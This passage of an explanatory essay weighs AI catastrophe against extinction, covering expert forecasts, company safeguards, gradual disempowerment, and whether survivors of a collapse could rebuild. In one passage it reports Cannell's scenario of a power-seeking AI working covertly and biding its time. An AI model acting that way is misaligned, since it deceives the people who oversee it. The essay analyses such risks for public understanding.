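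The low bar does create a risk of confusion, because a reader who sees the words "catastrophic risk" in a company's report may imagine the end of the world. Researchers use the term loosely as well. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. That sounds very different from the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.08 to 1 per cent, but the definitions explain much of the gap:

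| Where the term appears | Deaths required | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion of property damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, "major harm event" | At least 50 | $100 billion of damage |
| MIT, "catastrophic" | For example, more than 1 million | Over $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy |
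| Forecasting Research Institute, "catastrophe" | More than a tenth of humanity, about 820 million | None |
| 2022 tournament, "extinction" | All but fewer than 5,000 people | None |

If the 18 risks in the MIT survey were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.9^18, or about 15 per cent, leaving an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But the risks overlap heavily, since one cyberattack could count under several of them, so the combined chance is lower. The survey is better evidence of which dangers worry specialists than of how likely a disaster is.

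### Signs of severe harm

Most of the direct evidence concerns harms near the top of that table. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large expert panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals and state-backed hackers were already using AI in their attacks. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The panel thought that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision.

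The companies' own reports are consistent with this. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would really help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

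"We could not rule it out" is weak evidence because it describes the limits of a test, and a company may have commercial reasons to make its product sound powerful. Good answers to a biologist's questions also don't show that a novice could do the laboratory work. The spying campaign is stronger evidence because it happened, but nobody died in it.

By 2026 companies and governments were taking more drastic steps. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general release, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took this as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. On 12 June, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These decisions show that people with inside knowledge thought severe harm plausible enough to give up some revenue or trade, but not how large a disaster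 they had in mind.

The median expert on the panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, and members of the public said 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

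The 62 per cent figure does not support fears of mass death. Disasters that kill 820 million people are a small subset of those that kill 50, so a high probability for the larger set does not set a minimum probability for the smaller one. The same median expert gave only a 1 to 5 per cent probability of a catastrophe by 2050. Sceptics are wrong to infer from "no extinction" that there will be no mass death, but it is also a mistake for worried people to treat each cyberattack as a step towards the death of millions.

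An AI could also make disasters worse without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a deeper understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics and relativity contributed to modern medicine and computing, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that people used purely as a tool would speed up discoveries with both kinds of use and put the results within reach of small groups. Physical limits on AI don't resolve Nielsen's worry, which is that the laws of physics allow far more destruction than people have so far worked out how to cause.

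### Disempowerment without mass death

Humanity could also lose control of its future even if hardly anyone died. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe one way in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI came to do this work better and more cheaply, companies and states would need people less and have less reason to look after them.

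Each change would make the others easier. A company that earned its money from AI could use it to lobby for laws that favored AI-run companies. A government that taxed those companies could ignore its voters without losing revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries whose governments are funded by oil, where rulers who don't depend on their citizens' taxes often give them little say. This account doesn't require any AI to plot against people or disobey orders, because each manager and minister picks the cheaper and better option, and those who refuse fall behind competitors who don't.

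Physical limits offer hardly any protection against this. Slow experiments, the time it takes to build factories and the difficulty of acting in secret are serious obstacles to a sudden attack, but they don't stop a change that takes decades and happens in public. The machines only have to cost less than people, which doesn't require them to approach any hard limit.

The argument's weak points are political. Rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. People might also use AI advisers to notice what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while someone is willing to enforce the result, and that a state with automated police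 and soldiers would not need anyone's consent. But both sides are extrapolating a long way, because nobody has seen an economy that could do without people.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule the system and the ability to replace it, so delegation alone is not disempowerment. Losing control becomes an existential catastrophe only when people have no realistic way to regain it. A hospital that lets software draw up its rotas can return to a human manager next month, but the people of a country whose army consists of machines that obey only its ruler may have no way to regain control.

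Experts appear to take milder versions seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Only China and Russia are today. MIT's panel ranked the concentration of power among the five most severe AI risks, and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it above 10 per cent even with affordable precautions. In both cases, however, the people gaining power would mostly be other humans. A dictatorship that uses AI takes power from most people, but humanity as a whole loses its influence only if the dictator does too.

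Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a different slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one overwhelming event ends or cripples humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which AI causes many moderate harms, such as fraud, propaganda, surveillance and economic disruption. A society could survive each harm alone, but together they weaken it until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

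Some of these harms are already growing. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, twice as much as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. But societies recover between shocks and learn from them. Banks, for example, improve their defences after each wave of fraud. Kasirzadeh's account holds only if damage builds up faster than societies repair it, and rising losses alone don't show that. The account is also hard to test, because almost any social problem could count as part of the build-up. It is useful in practice because it directs attention to how harms combine, which a regulator who handles them one by one could easily miss.

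Jacob Cannell's remaining worry is economic. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* predicts that people will stay useful for a long time after AI has taken most of the better-paid intellectual jobs, because the human body is a very efficient general-purpose robot. Physical limits would help people here, if only for a while. An AI that wanted power would have no interest in killing its workforce, so Cannell expects it to work covertly. It could also wait, since it does not age. He thinks most people will die undramatically, when they can no longer afford the technology that would keep them alive.

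People could lose out without any attack. Suppose that a person needs $10 a day to live, and that a machine can do a day's human work for $8. No employer who can get the machine will pay a person more than $8, so nobody without other income can live by working. Economists often point out that people would always have something to sell, because even a superior producer gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest, but this doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules on American farms and in cities fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines, vote for a pension and rebel. Cannell's prediction therefore depends on people losing their property and their political power as well as their jobs.

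If he were right, the population might shrink over centuries through poverty and falling birth rates. About 4 per cent of people die in any five-year period, and the tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 10 per cent to die in that time, so such a slow decline might never meet it. The rule that P(C) is at least P(E) holds only if every extinction counts as a catastrophe, and definitions with a time limit exclude slow extinctions.

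### Fair rebuttals and moving goalposts

Critics who attack the extinction claim are often answering what its supporters said. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. If a critic shows that extinction is much harder to cause than supporters thought, they can't defend the claim by saying that a billion people might die instead. They should acknowledge that the original claim was wrong.

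Moving from a claim of extinction to a claim of lesser catastrophe matters most when the proposed policy stays the same. People who want a worldwide halt to AI development often justify the enormous sacrifices it would require by saying that the alternative is extinction. If they give up that premise, they need a new argument, with its own estimates, that a lesser disaster is likely enough and bad enough to justify the same sacrifices. A lesser disaster may meet that standard.

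Predictions of lesser catastrophes have a poor record too. Nielsen recalls growing up with warnings about overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, any of which people reasonably thought might harm hundreds of millions. Most of the direst predictions did not come true, sometimes because governments dealt with the problem, as they did when they banned the chemicals that destroy ozone, and sometimes because of changes that few people had foreseen. He concludes that it is easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". But he still thinks the danger from AI is rapidly getting worse.

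However, writers who warn of lesser catastrophes are not always retreating from a claim about extinction. In 2023, Nielsen separated catastrophic dangers from existential ones, and both Cannell and Richards and colleagues warned of mass death while doubting that AI would cause extinction. Refuting Yudkowsky does not refute any of them. Vermeer also describes the other AI-related harms as less severe but "more certain to occur".

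### How much worse extinction would be

Critics who insist on the difference between extinction and mass death have an unexpected ally in the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the difference was enormous. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, the death of 99 per cent of people, and the death of everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between the first two was greater, but he believed that the difference between the last two was very much greater.

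Counting only people now alive supports the majority. With a population of 8.2 billion, a war that killed 99 per cent would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add 82 million. But extinction would also prevent all later generations. Parfit notes that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth may remain habitable for at least a billion years more. Suppose, much more modestly, that the survivors' descendants would number a billion at any time, live for 80 years each and last for another million years, which is a typical span for a species of mammal. The number of future lives would be:

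1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 trillion

That is about 1,500 times as many people as the war in the second outcome would kill.

The comparison assumes that the survivors would rebuild and have a long future, and that it is bad if people who could have lived never do. People can reasonably reject either assumption. Many philosophers reject the second because someone who never exists cannot miss anything. On their view, killing everyone is worse than killing 99 per cent mainly because 82 million more people die. Samuel Scheffler gives another reason extinction would be worse, which even these philosophers can accept. Much of what people value, such as research on a disease that will take a century to cure, would lose its point if nobody came after them.

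These views lead to different priorities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an expected 8.2 million people now alive. The second lowers the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2 points, which saves an expected 16.4 million. A government that counts only present people should choose the second, but one that accepts Parfit's reasoning should choose the first, because that programme also protects an expected 12.5 billion future lives. The case for the second is stronger if a survivable disaster would make later extinction more likely.

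Parfit's argument gives critics a good reason to treat the extinction claim separately, and to want better evidence for it before money moves from other causes to preventing extinction. But it doesn't justify ignoring lesser catastrophes, since a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still be by far the worst thing that had ever happened.

### Policies for both kinds of risk

Many measures work against both dangers, so governments do not always have to choose between them. Vermeer's case for AI safety research does not depend on the threat of extinction. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release is useful whether the danger is an outbreak that kills a thousand people or one that kills a billion.

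The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to disagreements about AI's future. Some people think it is overhyped, some think it is powerful but manageable, and some expect it to become more capable than humans and hard to control. The federation looks for policies that would make sense under more than one of these views. Its recommendations include better testing, secure storage of AI models, stronger cyber defences and public health plans for when prevention fails.

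Other measures help with only one kind of risk. A stocked refuge on a remote island might save the species, but it would do almost nothing for the 820 million people who would die in a lesser catastrophe. Compensating victims of AI-assisted fraud would help people every year but would not affect the risk of extinction.

The biggest difference is that society can learn from moderate disasters. Air travel became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices. Governments could treat moderate AI disasters the same way, with reporting rules like California's and stricter rules after each failure. That approach is useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it, and it is a terrible way to handle a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. It would also fail against permanent disempowerment, because people would have lost the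 power to change the rules. Expensive precautions taken before any proof of harm are therefore easiest to justify against irreversible outcomes, which include extinction and permanent disempowerment, even if the latter kills no one.

Some measures reduce one danger and increase another. If governments allowed only a few trusted companies to run the most powerful AI, fewer criminals and terrorists could misuse it, but those companies and governments would gain the kind of power that worries Kulveit. Releasing the models to everyone would have the opposite effects. Nielsen accepts that openness may spread power more fairly in the short term, but he thinks it would give too many people the means to do great harm in the long term. He also suspects that keeping every superintelligence safe would require something close to universal surveillance, which a government could easily use against its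 citizens.

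## Whether survivors of a civilisational collapse would recover

Parfit assumes in his comparison that the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would rebuild. Vermeer assumes much the same when he says that a few thousand people could revive the species. Recovery would require some people to survive the first years, their descendants to avoid dying out, and somebody eventually to restart industry. The cause of the disaster would matter less than what it left behind, unless a hostile AI was still hunting the survivors.

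### The first years

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (Rodriguez 2020) is one of the few detailed attempts to work out how many people would survive. Luisa Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of almost all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months. She considered three disasters and judged how likely each was to end in extinction within about a generation. She expressed her answers in phrases such as "very unlikely", and Grilo (2022) lists the probabilities she attached to them in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

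| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent, as in a severe pandemic | 4 billion | None | Under 0.01% |
| 90 per cent, as in a large nuclear war | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | 1 to 10% |
| 99.99 per cent, as in a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | 10 to 30% |

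These are one person's judgements. Rodriguez reports spending about one to ten hours on each part of the problem and calls the result a first step.

She estimates that if a pandemic killed half of humanity and all industry stopped, the food in shops and grain stores would keep the four billion survivors alive for several months to a year. She expects that they would fight over it until 10 to 100 million were left. The remaining food might then last between a year and a decade, a "grace period" in which people could learn to farm, fish and hunt.

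Learning these skills in a hurry can be fatal. In the 1840s more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for centuries, because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and that other survivors would have knives, lighters and books. She searched a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved such explorers and found almost all of it. People who have read about seal hunting may still fail to catch a seal, but humanity could survive even if most people failed to feed themselves. If only one in a thousand of 800 million survivors learned to do so, 800,000 people would remain.

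Severe cooling would make farming much harder, though more so in some regions than others. Rodriguez cites models of a war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees in the northern hemisphere and by 5 to 10 in the southern. Farming might continue in Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America and Africa, and the cooling would last ten years at most.

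One commenter on her study thought it far too pessimistic about the pandemic, because half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running. Another replied that workers in critical industries would stay at home if a pandemic seemed likely to kill half the population, and that soldiers could not replace them. They had also heard that modern crops might yield less than traditional varieties without fertiliser and pesticides. Which commenter is right changes the death toll by billions but hardly changes the chance of extinction, since hunting and gathering alone could support roughly 10 million people.

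### Scattered groups and shared dangers

Rodriguez's main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate places. Suppose that 800,000 people are spread over 800 groups of 1,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

That is about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, the chance rises to 45 per cent. But Rodriguez thinks a group of that size would have at most a 90 per cent chance of dying out, which lowers the chance that all 80 die out to about one in 5,000.

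The result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there is a one in ten chance that harvests fail everywhere for longer than the food stores last, the risk of extinction is at least 10 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez recognises this problem and names some shared dangers, including a cold climate and survivors crowded into a single habitable region. Her overall estimate of 10 to 30 per cent allows for them. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if the disaster does no other damage.

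### How few people are enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest one with a good chance of lasting for a chosen period. Rodriguez estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes. Biologists have studied minimum viable populations using both genetics and demography.

In a small population, relatives have children together and harmful genes become more common. Under a rule of thumb from 1980, a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid this in the short term and 500 to stay adaptable in the long term. The effective size is the size of an ideal, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. In real species it averages about a tenth of the head count, so the two thresholds correspond to roughly 500 and 5,000 people. Some biologists want to double both thresholds, according to a study of British otters, *Spatio‐Temporal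 Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*.

A small population can die out through bad luck before inbreeding destroys it. Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, simulated the first settlement of Australia and New Guinea, then a single landmass, using birth and death rates from modern hunter-gatherers. A founding group of 1,300 to 1,550 people had about a 10 per cent chance of falling below 50 within 100 generations (some 2,800 years). The risk was about the same if 130 people arrived every 70 years for 700 years, which suggests that small bands of survivors could last if newcomers joined them occasionally.

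Some human populations have grown from very few founders. Bradshaw and colleagues cite genetic estimates of 170 to 230 founding women for the Māori of New Zealand and an effective population as small as 70 for the first Americans. The Mlabri, a few hundred hunter-gatherers in Thailand and Laos, may all descend from one woman through the female line, according to *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group*. These cases show that a population can grow from so few people, but not how often this happens, because geneticists can study only the groups that lasted.

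Our ancestors may have narrowly escaped extinction. A 2023 analysis of modern genomes found that their breeding population fell to about 1,280 some 930,000 years ago and stayed there for 117,000 years, as Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago* reports. Other scientists doubted the result, according to The Jakarta Post's *Skepticism about claim human ancestors nearly went extinct* (2023).

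### Regrowth from 5,000 people

Suppose that 5,000 people survive in one place and that their numbers grow at a steady rate. The time they need to reach a given population is:

years = ln(target ÷ 5,000) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

At 0.85 per cent a year, they would take about 1,400 years (12.2 ÷ 0.00846) to reach one billion, the world's population in about 1800. The first two rates in the table come from Bradshaw and colleagues, and the third is close to the fastest the world population has ever grown, in the late 1960s.

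| Yearly growth | Years to 10 million | To 1 billion | To 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37%, average hunter-gatherers | 2,100 | 3,300 | 3,900 |
| 0.85%, people who forage and garden | 900 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| 2%, the world in the late 1960s | 380 | 620 | 720 |

Steady growth is an optimistic assumption. At the lowest rate, an epidemic that killed a tenth of the group would undo 28 years of growth. Food also runs short as a population grows. The world's population took almost ten thousand years to grow from perhaps 10 million in 8000 BC to one billion, an average of less than 0.05 per cent a year. At that pace, 5,000 people would need about 26,000 years to reach one billion.

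Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago, and several thousand people lived there by hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived. The population survived but never grew into millions. A few thousand survivors of a collapse could therefore prevent human extinction without ever rebuilding civilisation.

### Whether industry would return

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that industry would very probably return after a collapse. One of his examples is Hiroshima, where an atomic bomb destroyed most of the city but the population was back to its pre-war level by the late 1950s.

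Rodriguez gives a more detailed argument in a draft on recovery that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published later. MacAskill advised on the wider project, so their views are not independent. She points out that people invented farming separately in several regions after the last ice age, so survivors who had forgotten how to farm would probably reinvent it. Whether they would repeat the Industrial Revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once. Some historians think Rome and eleventh-century China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and inventive culture.

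From this she estimates that industry would return in 100 to 3,700 years, or in 1,000 to 33,000 if Britain was unusually lucky. She compares these periods with a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. This gives her a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery. But that is only the chance that people would survive long enough to rebuild industry. She assumes that they would rebuild it if they had the time, which is the point in dispute. Rodriguez has since warned that parts of the draft are likely to be substantially wrong, and she now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely.

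People who expect recovery often cite the Black Death, which killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Survivors had more land and tools each, and wages rose. Some historians think this helped bring about the Industrial Revolution, though the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains had disappeared within a century. But Europeans kept farming, trading and paying taxes throughout. The plague is therefore good evidence that a society can lose a third of its people without collapsing, and much weaker evidence about whether one would recover after a collapse.

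### Lost skills

Societies sometimes lose important skills. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. European builders largely lost the art of making concrete until the nineteenth century, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Small populations are especially at risk because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group has fewer exceptional pupils to make up for it.

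Rodriguez replies that neither the islanders nor the medieval builders had modern libraries. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions, where books last longest, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Soon after the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's chief librarian how they might microfilm the most important books and bury about ten copies in different parts of the United States. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

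Books would help less with skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery. Leftover objects could make up for some of the missing skills. Inventors took 200 to 300 years to develop the first precise metal screw thread, but anyone who found a good one in an abandoned workshop could use it to cut more.

### Fuel, metal and climate

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilisation and supervised Rodriguez's research, is less confident about energy. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, argues that people have already used the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Metals are a smaller problem because much of what miners have dug up is still in cars, bridges and cables and, unlike burnt coal, can be used again.

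Early steam engines wasted almost all the heat in their fuel and paid for themselves mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. In a passage reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell asks whether anyone without cheap coal would build such wasteful machines for long enough to improve them. Waterwheels and windmills could supply some power, but industry also needs great heat to make iron, cement and glass. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight cannot easily match the heat of a blast furnace, so Dartnell concludes, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, that people would have to burn something. Charcoal is the obvious candidate, and some Brazilian ironworks still use it.

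Britain mined about 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850. Dry wood gives about two-thirds as much heat as the same weight of coal, so replacing that coal would have taken roughly 75 million tonnes of wood a year. If a hectare of managed woodland grows 5 tonnes a year, growing that much wood would take about 15 million hectares, or about two-thirds of Great Britain. Turning wood into charcoal wastes at least half of the heat, so replacing the coal with charcoal would have taken more land than Britain had.

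After a collapse, land would be plentiful. At the same yield, less than 1 per cent of the world's forests could supply that much charcoal. The difficulty would be transporting it, because it would come from a huge area rather than a single mine. Industry without coal would probably be smaller, more scattered and slower to develop, but the calculation does not show that it would be impossible.

Some accessible coal also remains. Rodriguez notes that a single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tonnes in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. The comparison overstates what survivors could extract, since the mine relies on enormous machines to remove the rock above the coal. She accepts that there might be enough fuel for one or a few recoveries, but not for many. MacAskill likewise made an exception in 2022 for a world that had used up its fossil fuels, and cited Dartnell's essay.

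Climate is the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. Farming began in a mild and stable climate, and extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors would also have to keep their soil fertile. Wood ash supplies potassium and manure supplies nitrogen, but rain washes much of the phosphorus out of fields. Crushed bones can replace it on a small scale. Bones work better as fertiliser when treated with sulphuric acid, but miners have already taken most of the easily reached sulphur. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but this requires more chemistry.

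Recovery therefore depends partly on when the collapse happens. If the world keeps burning fossil fuels, people rebuilding in 2130 would have less easily mined coal and a hotter planet than people rebuilding in 2030.

### How far past collapses are a guide

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts that people would cope as well with a modern collapse as with earlier ones. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on estimates of how long more than 440 states lasted over the past five thousand years. He argues that most past collapses were regional and often left ordinary people better off, because they escaped taxes and domination and went back to farming. After the fall of Rome, he says in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, "people actually got taller and healthier".

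Even if skeletons show that the survivors were healthier, the collapse may still have done great harm. The city of Rome had depended on grain shipped from Africa, and its population fell from perhaps a million to some tens of thousands. Most people today are in a position more like that of those city-dwellers than that of a Gallic farmer. According to a summary by the International Environment Forum, Kemp himself says that people now have specialised jobs, depend on worldwide infrastructure and mostly cannot feed themselves. He adds that rulers often turn violent as they lose control, and some now have nuclear weapons.

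Kemp's publisher, Penguin Australia (2025), describes a future collapse as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". His evidence supports "global" and "swift" better than "irreversible". Failures can spread quickly through a connected economy, but nobody has seen a global collapse, so the historical record can't show that one would be permanent. Roughly a quarter of the world's people earn their living from agriculture, and many of them farm small plots with little machinery. A collapse would probably kill a far larger share of people in London than in rural Malawi.

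Records of how long states lasted are also an imperfect guide to collapse. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, but its people kept their homes, railways and hospitals. Even when a society did collapse, its neighbours usually survived. The Greeks lost writing after their palaces fell around 1200 BC and regained it about four centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. The rest of Japan helped Hiroshima rebuild. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such neighbours, although they would have far more books and tools to learn from than the Greeks had. Local cases are therefore good evidence that people can survive the loss of a state, but very weak evidence about whether they could restart industry without outside help.

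## How a collapse could raise the risk of self-destruction

Survivors of a collapse could still die out later because of the harm they did to one another, or because nobody was left to contain existing dangers. An argument that AI could never kill everyone directly does not rule out these possibilities.

### Collapse as a risk factor

Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 paper on flawed safety arguments, set out the idea of a risk factor in his book *The Precipice* (2020), drawing partly on public health. Statisticians can count the deaths from each disease, but they can also estimate how many people would live longer if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to several diseases. Similarly, a war between great powers might leave plenty of survivors and still make an existential catastrophe more likely. *Existential risk factor*, an online reference entry that cites Ord's book,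 also defines a security factor, which makes such a catastrophe less likely.

Ord measures a risk factor by taking the total existential risk as things stand and subtracting the risk that would remain if the factor were as small as possible. He puts the total for the next hundred years at about one in six, and he has guessed that removing the threat of great-power war might cut that by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. Both figures are his personal judgements. In a later update, Ord wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war.

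For a disaster that might cause a collapse, the total risk of extinction is:

P(extinction) = P(direct extinction) + P(collapse without immediate extinction) × P(later extinction, given that collapse)

Suppose that the argument from physical limits succeeds completely against direct extinction, so the first term is zero. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a collapse, and the survivors then have a 10 per cent chance of dying out as a result, the total is:

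0 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

That is 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. The inputs are invented, but they show that a risk of extinction can remain even if no AI could kill everyone directly.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar formula and call it "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". It always holds because its last probability is conditional on the collapse, but it is no reason to believe any particular number. Anyone who blames a later extinction on the collapse also has to explain how the collapse led to it.

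They add that the probability of extinction after a collapse can mislead people who judge a policy by it alone. Suppose the 5 per cent chance of collapse consists of a 4 per cent chance of a mild collapse, which has a 5 per cent chance of leading to extinction, and a 1 per cent chance of a severe one, which has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The total risk is still 0.5 per cent. If governments prevented every mild collapse, the chance of extinction after a collapse would triple from 10 to 30 per cent, but the total risk would fall to 0.3 per cent.

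### War among the survivors

A nuclear war or pandemic could ruin the food supply but leave many weapons intact. Some nuclear warheads are on submarines built to survive a first attack. Governments that still had working armed forces but could no longer feed their people might fight over the few regions where crops still grew.

A second war could be dangerous even if it did not reach everyone. If the first disaster left 800 million people and later fighting and famine killed 99.9 per cent of them, 800,000 would remain. Luisa Rodriguez put the chance of extinction with that many survivors at 10 to 30 per cent. Two disasters that humanity would probably survive separately could therefore threaten it together.

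There is good evidence that states fight over food and land. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 partly to seize Ukraine's grain. But Germany had a well-fed army and an industrial economy. Starving people are often too weak and disorganised to fight. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, and the country's 1848 rebellion was little more than a skirmish around a farmhouse. Rodriguez thought it unlikely that survivors who could barely meet their basic needs would manage to use weapons of mass destruction, though she was not very confident.

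Nuclear arsenals would also become unreliable within decades if nobody maintained them, because modern warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that loses half its atoms every 12 years. The danger from leftover weapons would be greatest soon after the collapse, while some governments and armies still functioned.

We can only guess whether survivors would use such weapons. The video channel A Happier World notes that no past collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's people. But none of those collapses happened in a world full of nuclear weapons.

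### Unguarded weapons, reactors and laboratories

Dangerous materials stay safe partly because someone pays the guards, repairs the alarms and keeps the power on. These protections can fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may depend on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. They add that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed.

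The best test so far came in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in four new countries. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all of theirs to Russia. No warhead is known to have gone missing, but smugglers did obtain some nuclear material, including nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium that police seized in Prague in 1994. So weapons can stay under control when the state that built them disappears. But most of the Soviet army, ministries and laboratories kept working, and the United States paid for much of the clean-up, whereas after a global collapse there would be no outside country able to help.

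A smaller accident shows what can happen when people no longer know what they are handling. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic. They and their neighbours passed around the glowing powder inside it as a curiosity. Four people died, and about 250 were contaminated.

Nuclear reactors need cooling even after they shut down. In 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down despite engineers' constant efforts to save them. The world has more than 400 power reactors, so a long worldwide power failure could cause many such accidents. Rodriguez expected fallout from reactors and weapons to raise the death toll for years but not to spread widely enough to threaten the species.

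Laboratories that store dangerous germs are harder to assess. In 1978 smallpox infected a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and she is the last person known to have died of the disease. That happened in a working university in peacetime. After a collapse, fewer people would guard the samples, but fewer people would travel and spread an infection, and many samples would spoil when the freezers failed. There is solid evidence that unguarded materials can kill people, but none that they could kill all the survivors of a collapse.

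### Dangers that return when upkeep stops

Some technologies hold back a danger without removing it. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and much of it stays dry only because pumps keep running. If the pumps stopped, the flood would be a regional disaster. If a technology were holding back a danger to the whole world, its failure could cause a global disaster.

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes such a case, in which governments cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight while greenhouse gas emissions continue. This could cost as little as a few billion dollars a year, but the particles fall out of the air within about five years and must be continually replaced. If the spraying stopped, the temperature would climb back to where it would have been without it. Simulations suggest a rise of about 2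 degrees Celsius per decade, which, according to the paper, was ten times the rate of warming when it was written.

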